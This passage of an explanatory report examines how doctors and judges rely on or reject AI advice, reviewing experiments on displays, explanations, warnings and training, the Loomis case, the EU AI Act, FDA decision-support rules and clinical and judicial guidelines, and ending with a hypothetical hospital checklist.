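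The same person can feel pressure both to follow AI advice and to avoid it. A radiologist may order a scan that seems pointless because a jury could later hear about the AI's warning, then avoid using a language model on the next case because colleagues might find out. Judges in Kentucky may have accepted recommendations to release defendants because the legislature would share the blame if something went wrong. A judge who does this may still refuse AI help with legal research because any invented citation would appear in an opinion under the judge's name.

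These professionals are responding to the consequences they expect for themselves, and they can do so without believing that machines give worse advice than people. Their response can be rational even when it harms a patient or defendant. Algorithm aversion, by contrast, would affect their decisions even if nobody else ever knew about the advice.

An experiment could separate the two by varying both the label on the advice and whether anyone else will see how the doctor responded to it. Here are invented rates at which doctors reject right advice:

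| | Advice labelled as human | Advice labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will know | 20% | 20% |
| Colleagues will know | 20% | 35% |

These results would suggest that doctors were worried about their reputations, because the label makes no difference in private. If they also rejected 35% of the AI advice in private, the cause would more likely be their own opinion of AI, whether from prejudice or from experience with poor software. The difference matters to a hospital because evidence that the AI is accurate might change a doctor's opinion of it but would not remove the fear of looking incompetent.

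## Experiments on presenting advice and training its users

A hospital or court can change how AI advice looks, when it arrives and what people learn about the tool beforehand. A good change makes people accept correct advice more often or reject wrong advice more often, without making them worse at the other.

Counting how often people agree with the AI can hide harm. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a hospital tries two new displays:

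| | Old display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% | 84% | 74% |
| Right decisions | 72 | 68 | 78 |

Display A raises doctors' agreement with the advice by 16 points, but they now accept nearly all the wrong advice and make four more errors than before. Display B raises agreement less but improves their decisions.

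Agreeing with the AI more often can also improve decisions, even if people get no better at spotting its mistakes. If acceptance of right and wrong advice both rose by 10 percentage points, doctors would gain 8 right decisions and lose 2, because this AI is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Participants accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw one overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. Both figures were below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the advice. With the added information, participants agreed with the AI more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

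Many studies look at only one of the two errors. Raees and Papangelis counted 13 that measured over-reliance and only 8 that measured under-reliance.

Even when a study measures both errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, its results depend partly on luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications where an AI predicts that each applicant is unlikely to default. If only one applicant defaults, accepting the advice counts as right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. The same can happen with two defendants who have identical records, so no way of presenting the advice could get a judge to reject every wrong prediction.

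### Who gives an opinion first

The German breast-screening software withholds its strongest alerts until the radiologist has formed an opinion. One reason to do this is to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the AI or the doctor gives an opinion first. They recruited 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, who had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups the AI also compared the two opinions and criticised each diagnosis.

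| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error runs from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 points in favour of AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (margin of error 1 to 16 points), but this was a secondary result.

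The 75% is the second-opinion doctors' score on their first answers, not the score of a separate group, so part of their improvement may come from looking at each case twice. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether seeing the AI first makes doctors accept more wrong advice. Anchoring on an AI that scores 87% does little harm, since a doctor who copied all its answers would also score 87%. Seeing the advice first might do more harm with a less accurate AI.

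The trial found signs that the AI anchored on the doctor's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not, although it had been told to analyse the case before considering them. A doctor who gets this kind of second opinion may mistake a repeat of their own diagnoses for independent support. A hospital could avoid the problem by running the AI on the case alone and hiding its answer until the doctor has recorded an opinion.

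Asking people for their own opinion first is one way to make them think before accepting advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which requiring people to engage with an explanation before deciding reduced over-reliance.

### Warnings

After Eric Loomis's appeal, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed sentencing judges to see COMPAS scores only with written warnings about the tool's limits. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings on 878 US laypeople with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known reoffending outcomes.

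According to a summary from Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

Reliance on the advice clearly fell only when the researchers gave participants feedback, paid them for right answers and added strong graphical warnings. But the strongest warning seems to have increased under-reliance, because participants followed the advice less when it was closer to the truth.

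These participants were not judges, who may already know the information in the warnings. But a general warning is limited for any reader because it is the same in every case, so a judge who reads that COMPAS makes mistakes does not learn whether it has made one about this defendant. Cautious wording from the AI itself can have the same limitation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

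### Overall accuracy and similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Participants made better decisions when they were shown how the AI had performed on similar past cases, especially when it was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy, which is the same figure in every case, did not improve their decisions.

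For example, suppose an AI is right in 850 of 1,000 cases: 760 of the 800 common ones and 90 of the 200 unusual ones. A doctor who knows only that it is right 85% of the time has little reason to override it. If the doctor also knows that it is right in only 45% of unusual cases, they can decide those cases themselves. If they get 140 of them right and follow the AI in the common cases, they make 900 right decisions, compared with 850 if they always follow the AI.

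Someone has to decide which past cases count as similar, and there may be few of them. If the AI was right in 15 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy in such cases could be from about 53% to 89%. A hospital also needs to know the right answers for those cases, which is much easier for biopsied tumours than for rejected alerts. A court would also face the problem of selective labels.

Gurney, Wang and colleagues draw recommendations for clinical practice from the study, but their abstract doesn't say whether the participants were clinicians. Physicians might gain less from the extra figures if they already know where a tool is weak, or if they ignore the figures when they are busy. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may disregard complicated information about uncertainty and treat the output as either right or wrong.

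Confidence scores also vary from case to case, but they come from the AI, which can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. Knowing when to doubt the AI helps people only if they can decide better than it in those cases. Doctors often can, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research in which AI assistance with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than assistance without them.

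### Explanations

An explanation might help a doctor find the mistake in wrong advice, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. Most of the older research found that explanations made wrong advice more convincing or did not improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations could encourage people to accept advice but did not improve performance more than confidence scores alone did. Another study in the same review found that explanations made people more likely to accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice.

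*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested adding either a language model's explanation or a stated probability to an AI's answers on RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles. With explanations, participants agreed with right answers 84.2% of the time and recovered from wrong ones 16.2% of the time. With probabilities, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. If these rates stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, explanations would lead to more right answers than probabilities only when the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. The study found no statistical evidence that either addition improved accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

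More encouraging evidence comes from 101 US radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 written cases with scans. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was itself right or wrong:

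| | Diagnosis only | Step-by-step reasoning | Ranked list of five diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top diagnosis was right | 75% | 80% | 65% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 12.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Right diagnosis accepted | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| Wrong diagnosis accepted | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with a ranked list, but not when it is compared with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted correct diagnoses more often than those who saw only a diagnosis, but they accepted wrong ones about as often.

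The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting one more case right than when it gave only a diagnosis. Each case counted for 5 points, so better advice could explain much of the 7-point gap between those two groups. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but this left out the cases where the format might have mattered most.

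Citations are another kind of explanation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* studied 46 dermatology physicians. The AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Physicians therefore had good reason to give more weight to answers that seemed well supported. But they were much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one when the wrong one seemed to have support. The study did not randomise the citations, so some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

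*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. An explanation is most useful when it makes the answer easier to check. A marked region on a scan shows a radiologist where to look again, while a paragraph about the patient's symptoms may only repeat what the doctor already knows.

### One recommendation or several options

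The ranked list did badly in the radiology experiment even though it gave doctors more diagnoses to consider. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, expected that less direct advice would protect doctors from over-reliance. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complicated written cases and asked them to choose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

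| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice changed physicians' results significantly compared with working without AI. But physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those told which options to avoid, and far better than they would have done by always following the recommendation.

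Some of the physicians' responses fell between accepting and rejecting the advice. Physicians shown one recommendation chose exactly that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for physicians who had not seen it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. However, they were more likely to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug dose with a little less fluid, when the advice was poor than when it was good. With poor advice, these neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further from the recommendation.

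A wrong recommendation can therefore lead to a better decision if it makes the doctor reconsider. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had received a single recommendation. This is a small number, and the analysis of neighbouring treatments was secondary. The finding is also limited to decisions with many possible answers. A judge could adjust a poor sentencing recommendation in the same way, but a doctor deciding whether to operate has only two options.

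### Letting people adjust the output

Most research on overcoming algorithm aversion has aimed to get people to use algorithms at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use either a statistical model's predictions, which were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, or their own.

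In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions. When they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
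| 10 percentiles | 71% |

More people used the model when they could adjust it, even slightly. They made smaller errors because of this greater use, not because they were better at forecasting.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect among 280 online participants who predicted bicycle rentals. The share choosing the model rose from 51% to 74% when participants could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles. Showing them how the model worked made little difference, as 64% chose it with an explanation and 60% without one. Participants who could adjust the model's predictions freely made them worse, with an average error of 100 bicycles compared with about 80 for the model alone.

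None of these participants were doctors or judges doing their jobs. The studies tested whether people would choose a model that usually outperformed them, not whether they could spot its errors. Doctors and judges can usually override AI advice already, so giving them control is hardly a new remedy. The finding that people tolerate limits on their control may be more useful. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could make only limited changes were about as satisfied as those who could make any change, and the limits led to better forecasts after feedback.

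A court could apply this by letting judges move a risk score up or down by at most one point. That would limit the damage from poor overrides, but it could stop a judge from making a large correction for a rare and decisive fact, such as Meehl's broken leg. A sensible rule would let judges exceed the limit if they recorded a fact that the score did not include.

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, which means that a randomly chosen person who received a remedy would show less aversion than one who did not about 56% of the time. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect of 0.55, which raises that figure to about 65%.

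These figures measure how far aversion fell, not whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Capogrosso and colleagues see promise in telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. This could reduce under-reliance on a good tool, but it doesn't help a doctor with the cases the tool gets wrong, and it would make a bad tool more dangerous.

Paying people to follow advice can also make them follow it when it is wrong. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that paying laypeople for accurate predictions about defendants did not make them more responsive to machine advice, but paying them to follow the advice did. A hospital that rewarded doctors for agreeing with its software could therefore lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

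### Training

All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had received training, but it did not fully protect them from planted errors. Because there was no untrained group for comparison, it is unclear how much the training helped. In Pakistan, targeted training changed how judges used JudgeGPT, but the logs do not show whether they got better at rejecting wrong answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors are also trained to use AI.

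To test whether training improves judgment about advice, researchers would have to randomise who gets the training and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Training that only made doctors more suspicious could reduce the number of right decisions they make. If an AI were right 80% of the time, and a course cut doctors' acceptance of its wrong advice from 40% to 20% but also cut their acceptance of its right advice from 90% to 80%, they would make four more right decisions per 100 by rejecting wrong advice and eight fewer by rejecting right advice, a net loss of four.

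The content of the course probably matters too. Participants in the study that Gurney, Wang and colleagues describe made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better. The researchers infer that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure rather than explanation. If so, practice cases should work better than lectures. But seeing 50 example cases did not stop the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment from counting the same evidence twice. Practice cases for radiologists may need to show them when the AI has found something new and when its finding is based on a shadow they have already considered.

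## Standards for relying on AI advice

Better displays and more training help only if a tool is worth relying on, and experts disagree about what makes it so. Some think a good track record is enough, even if nobody can follow how the tool reaches its answers. Others want models that people can understand, or at least reasons that a patient or defendant can contest.

### Is a good record enough?

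Doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so London argues that testing whether a treatment works can be a safer guide than a plausible explanation of why it works. A hospital should therefore require roughly the same evidence for an opaque AI tool as for a drug, namely good results in careful tests for a stated use.

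Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position, computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process behind it usually gives right answers. The evidence for this can come from checks of the software, tests of whether its results hold up under changed conditions, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. None of these requires knowing how the algorithm reached a particular answer. Durán and Jongsma add that a doctor with a justified belief about a patient must still deliberate about what to do.

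A good track record can be misleading, though. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care and so kept more of them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of the patients in most danger. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule the model had learned.

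Defenders of reliability can reply that the model was reliable for a different use. It predicted who would die under the usual care, while the hospital needed to know who could safely go without that care. A trial of that decision could reveal the difference without anyone looking inside the model. The reply is good where such a trial is possible, but reading the model's rule is quicker and puts no patients at risk. The reply is weaker in court because of the selective labels problem.

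### The case for models people can read

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) objects to opaque models. Many developers add a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. Rudin argues that if the simpler model matched the opaque one perfectly, nobody would need the opaque one. If it matches in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor or judge can't tell which cases those are.

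Rudin also argues that a model can usually be readable without losing accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and prior convictions. One such model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 items and a secret formula.

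A readable model also makes mistakes in a defendant's record easier to contest. If the hypothetical defendant charged with shoplifting in Dane County had someone else's jail sentence on his record, his lawyer could show that removing it would change the recommendation from cash bail to a signature bond. With COMPAS, the lawyer might spot the same error but could not show whether it affected the result.

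The best objection is that a readable model may not exist for every task. Radiology software and language models use far more information than a few rules can hold, and being readable does not make up for missing a patient's cancer. Rudin replies that developers often assume readable models are less accurate without testing them, and has worked on readable models for images too. One of the paper's proposals would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how well readable ones perform on the same task. This seems fair, since it would show how much accuracy a hospital or court would give up by choosing the readable model.

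People may also not use understandable models and explanations well. In the experiments on presenting advice, explanations often made people accept more advice without helping them reject wrong advice. Understandable models are therefore easier to justify as a way to find faults and contest errors than as a way to make doctors or judges better reviewers.

The case for requiring reasons is stronger in court than in medicine. Most patients mainly want the right diagnosis and can usually refuse a treatment they don't trust, but defendants can't refuse a sentence, and a court owes them reasons even if its prediction is right.

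### How a court answered in *Loomis*

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison mentioned his COMPAS scores at the hearing. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the formula was secret, that the scores described groups and not him, and that they improperly took account of his sex.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in 2016. It reasoned that the score drew on public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check and dispute that information. It also reasoned that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and that considering sex made the predictions more accurate. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

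The Wisconsin court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The presentence report must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

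This answer satisfies neither side of the dispute, because the court required neither a readable model nor local evidence of reliability. It accepted a warning that the local evidence was missing. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, such warnings did not change laypeople's bail decisions. The duty to give independent reasons is also hard to enforce, because a judge influenced by a score can usually find other reasons for the same sentence. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a problem in the case.

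### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. In health, these include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. In the courts, they include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Act also bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about criminal activity.

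Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, a hospital or court that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

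These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include judicial uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt.

Systems on the market before the new dates generally do not have to meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly. But the 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

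The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which are supposed to tell developers how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on developers' quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. That time could be useful if the standards include a measure of effective oversight, such as how many planted errors typical users catch. Without such a measure, a developer might try to satisfy Article 14 with a training leaflet and an override button.

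The 2026 amendments could also weaken the oversight rules for medical devices. They allow the European Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies. The amendments also softened a general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that staff reach a particular level.

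Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. It would cover many court decisions but not a diagnosis that a doctor makes with a medical device.

### When US law treats advice as a medical device

In the United States, the central question for medical software is whether it counts as a device at all. If it does not, it needs no FDA review before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that Congress set for software to escape device regulation. The software must meet all of them:

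| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse images, signals or patterns | Uses a radiologist's written report | Analyses the scan itself |
| Uses ordinary medical information | Uses one blood glucose result | Uses continuous glucose readings |
| Supports a health professional's judgment without directing it | Ranks treatment options for a doctor | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
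| Lets the professional review the basis for the advice | Names the guideline it used and any missing data | Sounds an alarm for sepsis |

The sepsis alarm fails the last criterion because a doctor facing an emergency has no time to review the basis for the advice. It also fails the third because it gives a specific diagnosis. The time frame of a prediction can also affect whether the FDA enforces its device rules. The FDA does not intend to enforce them against a tool that predicts future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would still oversee the same tool if it predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

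The National Law Review reports that the FDA, without first asking for public comment, eased enforcement in early January 2026 for some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. Such software would otherwise fail the third criterion. The leniency applies only when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The change may not increase over-reliance, because the evidence does not clearly favour lists over single recommendations. In one experiment, radiologists accepted wrong advice much more often when it came as a ranked list of five diagnoses than as a single diagnosis. A more serious problem is deciding when only one option is appropriate, since a doctor who already knew that would have little need for the software.

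The fourth criterion gives advocates of understandable models part of what they want, because software can be exempt from the device rules only if it reveals the basis for its advice. The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by describing the tool's inputs, data, method and test results in plain language. It also acknowledges automation bias and warns that urgency makes it worse, but says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". The exemption therefore requires that doctors be able to review the advice, but does not require evidence that they do it well. One reason to doubt that they do is that the dermatology physicians gave up right answers for wrong ones with supportive-looking citations.

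Language models make the boundary harder to draw, because the same product can summarise a guideline in one answer and recommend emergency treatment in the next. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

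### Guidelines for medical AI

Medical researchers have written more detailed standards than regulators have, but these standards are not legally binding. The broadest, FUTURE-AI (Lekadir et al., 2025), gives 30 recommendations for medical AI tools, from design to monitoring, under headings that include fairness, robustness and explainability. It recommends testing a tool with its intended users, logging its use and checking that it works in each local setting.

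DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are narrower because they specify what researchers should report about a study, not what a hospital should do. DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) covers small early studies of AI advice in real clinics. Researchers should report how often users agreed with the tool, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds. They should also describe the users, the tool's errors, and how users' performance changed with practice.

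CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the AI they tested, because a trial of one version is weak evidence about its replacement. They should also report how staff handled the AI's inputs, what skills users needed and how the output contributed to decisions, and either analyse the AI's errors or explain why they did not.

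These checklists make bad evidence easier to recognise. If a trial reports only that doctors with AI did no better, readers can't tell whether the advice was poor or the doctors rejected it. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult was more informative because it also reported how officers responded to the red alerts. The checklists are effective mainly when journals require them, and a study can follow every item and still show that a tool is useless.

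### Guidance for judges

Guidance for courts is newer and focuses more on judges' authority than on measuring results. UNESCO (2024) surveyed people working in justice systems in 2023 and found that 44% already used AI tools in their jobs, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

UNESCO published its final AI guidelines for courts in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes their 15 principles and their advice for court systems and individual judges, which emphasises human oversight and the ability to audit the tools. The guidelines are not binding, but countries can base binding rules on them. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a regulation in line with the guidelines. The regulation limits AI to a supporting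 role and requires disclosure when AI influences judicial work.

Other countries have mostly issued guidance. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* describes guidelines from Canada and Colombia, the latter written with UNESCO. Under the Canadian guidelines, judges should never delegate their decision-making authority to AI. In England and Wales, official guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own names.

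The most detailed guidance is the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), part of the Council of Europe. These guidelines are not binding either, though they draw on the European Convention on Human Rights, which is binding. They state that AI output must never bind a judge and that judges may refuse to receive it. Judges should thoroughly review any AI output they use, and the parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI helped with. Cases that could lead to someone's detention need full human involvement, with AI limited to technical support.

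CEPEJ also recommends introducing AI in stages. Courts would start with administrative tasks, then move to routine drafting, and only later use AI to research case law or propose drafts in standard cases. At the drafting stage, they should compare work done with and without the AI and check for bias in decisions. They should be able to return to the old system if the AI brings no measurable improvement. This approach fits the evidence much better than a general instruction to be careful.

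In its guidelines on generative AI, CEPEJ wants courts to use only "interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making processes". No current large language model fully meets this description, so the rule, read literally, would exclude nearly every tool the guidelines discuss. Courts would do better to require sources they can check and to use the tools only for tasks where checking is feasible.

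### Measuring the standards against the evidence

The evidence suggests three things that a standard should require: a test of people and tool together, a record of overrides, and validation where people will use the tool. Few standards require all three:

| Standard | Binding? | Tests people and tool together? | Records overrides? | Requires local validation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | In Wisconsin courts | No | No | No, only a warning if it is missing |
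| EU AI Act | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | Not expressly | Requires system logs but does not mention overrides | Not by each user, but data must suit the intended setting |
| FDA criteria | The law is, the guidance is not | In some cases | No | No, but doctors should get data to judge the fit |
| FUTURE-AI | No | Yes | Recommends logs of use | Yes |
| DECIDE-AI | Only if a journal insists | Yes, in early studies | Yes, with reasons | No |
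| CONSORT-AI | Only if a journal insists | Depends on the trial | Not expressly | No |
| CEPEJ guidelines | No | Yes, in pilots | No | Partly, through pilots |

The standards that call for the best evidence have the least legal force. The binding rules depend more on a human reviewer catching errors. *Loomis* relies on a judge who has read the warnings, and the FDA's exemption relies on a doctor who can review the basis for the advice. The AI Act at least recognises that overseers may defer to a machine, but making them aware of automation bias does not ensure that they will resist it. The trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did much worse when some of the advice contained planted errors.

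*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show, before adopting a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it as the policy assumes. The public could then review this evidence. Such tests take time and could delay a tool that already does better than people, but a hospital or court can start with a short, inexpensive test on past cases with known errors and use the results to decide whether a longer trial is worthwhile.

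CEPEJ holds that judges should not have to justify departing from AI advice, because a duty to explain only departures puts pressure on them to agree. That worry is reasonable, and the Kentucky judges who had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation may have felt such pressure. But without reasons, nobody can tell whether a judge overrode the advice because of a relevant fact, such as a hospital stay, or because of a bad mood. A court could ask for a short reason in every case, whether or not the judge agrees with the tool, and let researchers see the answers only without identifying the judge.

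### A checklist for one tool

The following checklist combines the requirements in these standards with the tests that most of them leave out. The example is hypothetical software that uses a patient's notes, vital signs and blood results to advise emergency doctors whether to order a scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung.

| Question | What the hospital finds |
|---|---|
| What decision is the tool for, and which rules apply? | Whether to order a scan, in an emergency. It is probably a device under FDA rules. |
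| Does it work on local patients? | It flags 80% of clots, not the 90% that the vendor advertised. |
| How do doctors do without it? | They miss fewer clots than the tool but order twice as many needless scans. |
| Do doctors decide better with it? | They order fewer needless scans. They may also miss fewer clots. |
| Which overrides help? | Ordering a scan against advice helps. Skipping a recommended one may not. |
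| Can people check and contest the advice? | Doctors see the main inputs and can correct them. Patients can ask about them. |
| Who answers for errors, and when does the tool go? | A named doctor reviews missed clots every month and can switch the tool off. |

To answer the second and third questions, the hospital runs the tool on 2,000 patients without showing anyone its advice, and follows all of them for three months to find clots that nobody scanned for. It then randomises its doctors, so that half see the advice for their next 2,000 patients. The other half work without it and get the same results as before. To keep the example simple, each group of 2,000 includes 100 patients with a clot, and the hospital counts a missed clot as 50 times as bad as a needless scan:

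| | Clots missed | Needless scans | Total harm, in needless scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 15 | 760 | 1,510 |
| Tool alone | 20 | 380 | 1,380 |
| Doctors with the tool | 10 | 600 | 1,100 |

Doctors with the tool do best, but the hospital should not advertise that it saves lives, because the difference between 15 and 10 missed clots could easily be due to chance. The fall in needless scans is too large to be explained that way. The ranking also depends on counting a missed clot as 50 times as bad as a needless scan. If it were only 20 times as bad, the tool alone would come out slightly ahead of the doctors using it.

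The overrides need the same weighting. Doctors departed from the advice 398 times:

| | Overrides | Override was right | Share needed to do more good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advised no scan, doctor ordered one | 314 | 14 (4%) | 2% |
| Tool advised a scan, doctor did not order one | 84 | 80 (95%) | 98% |

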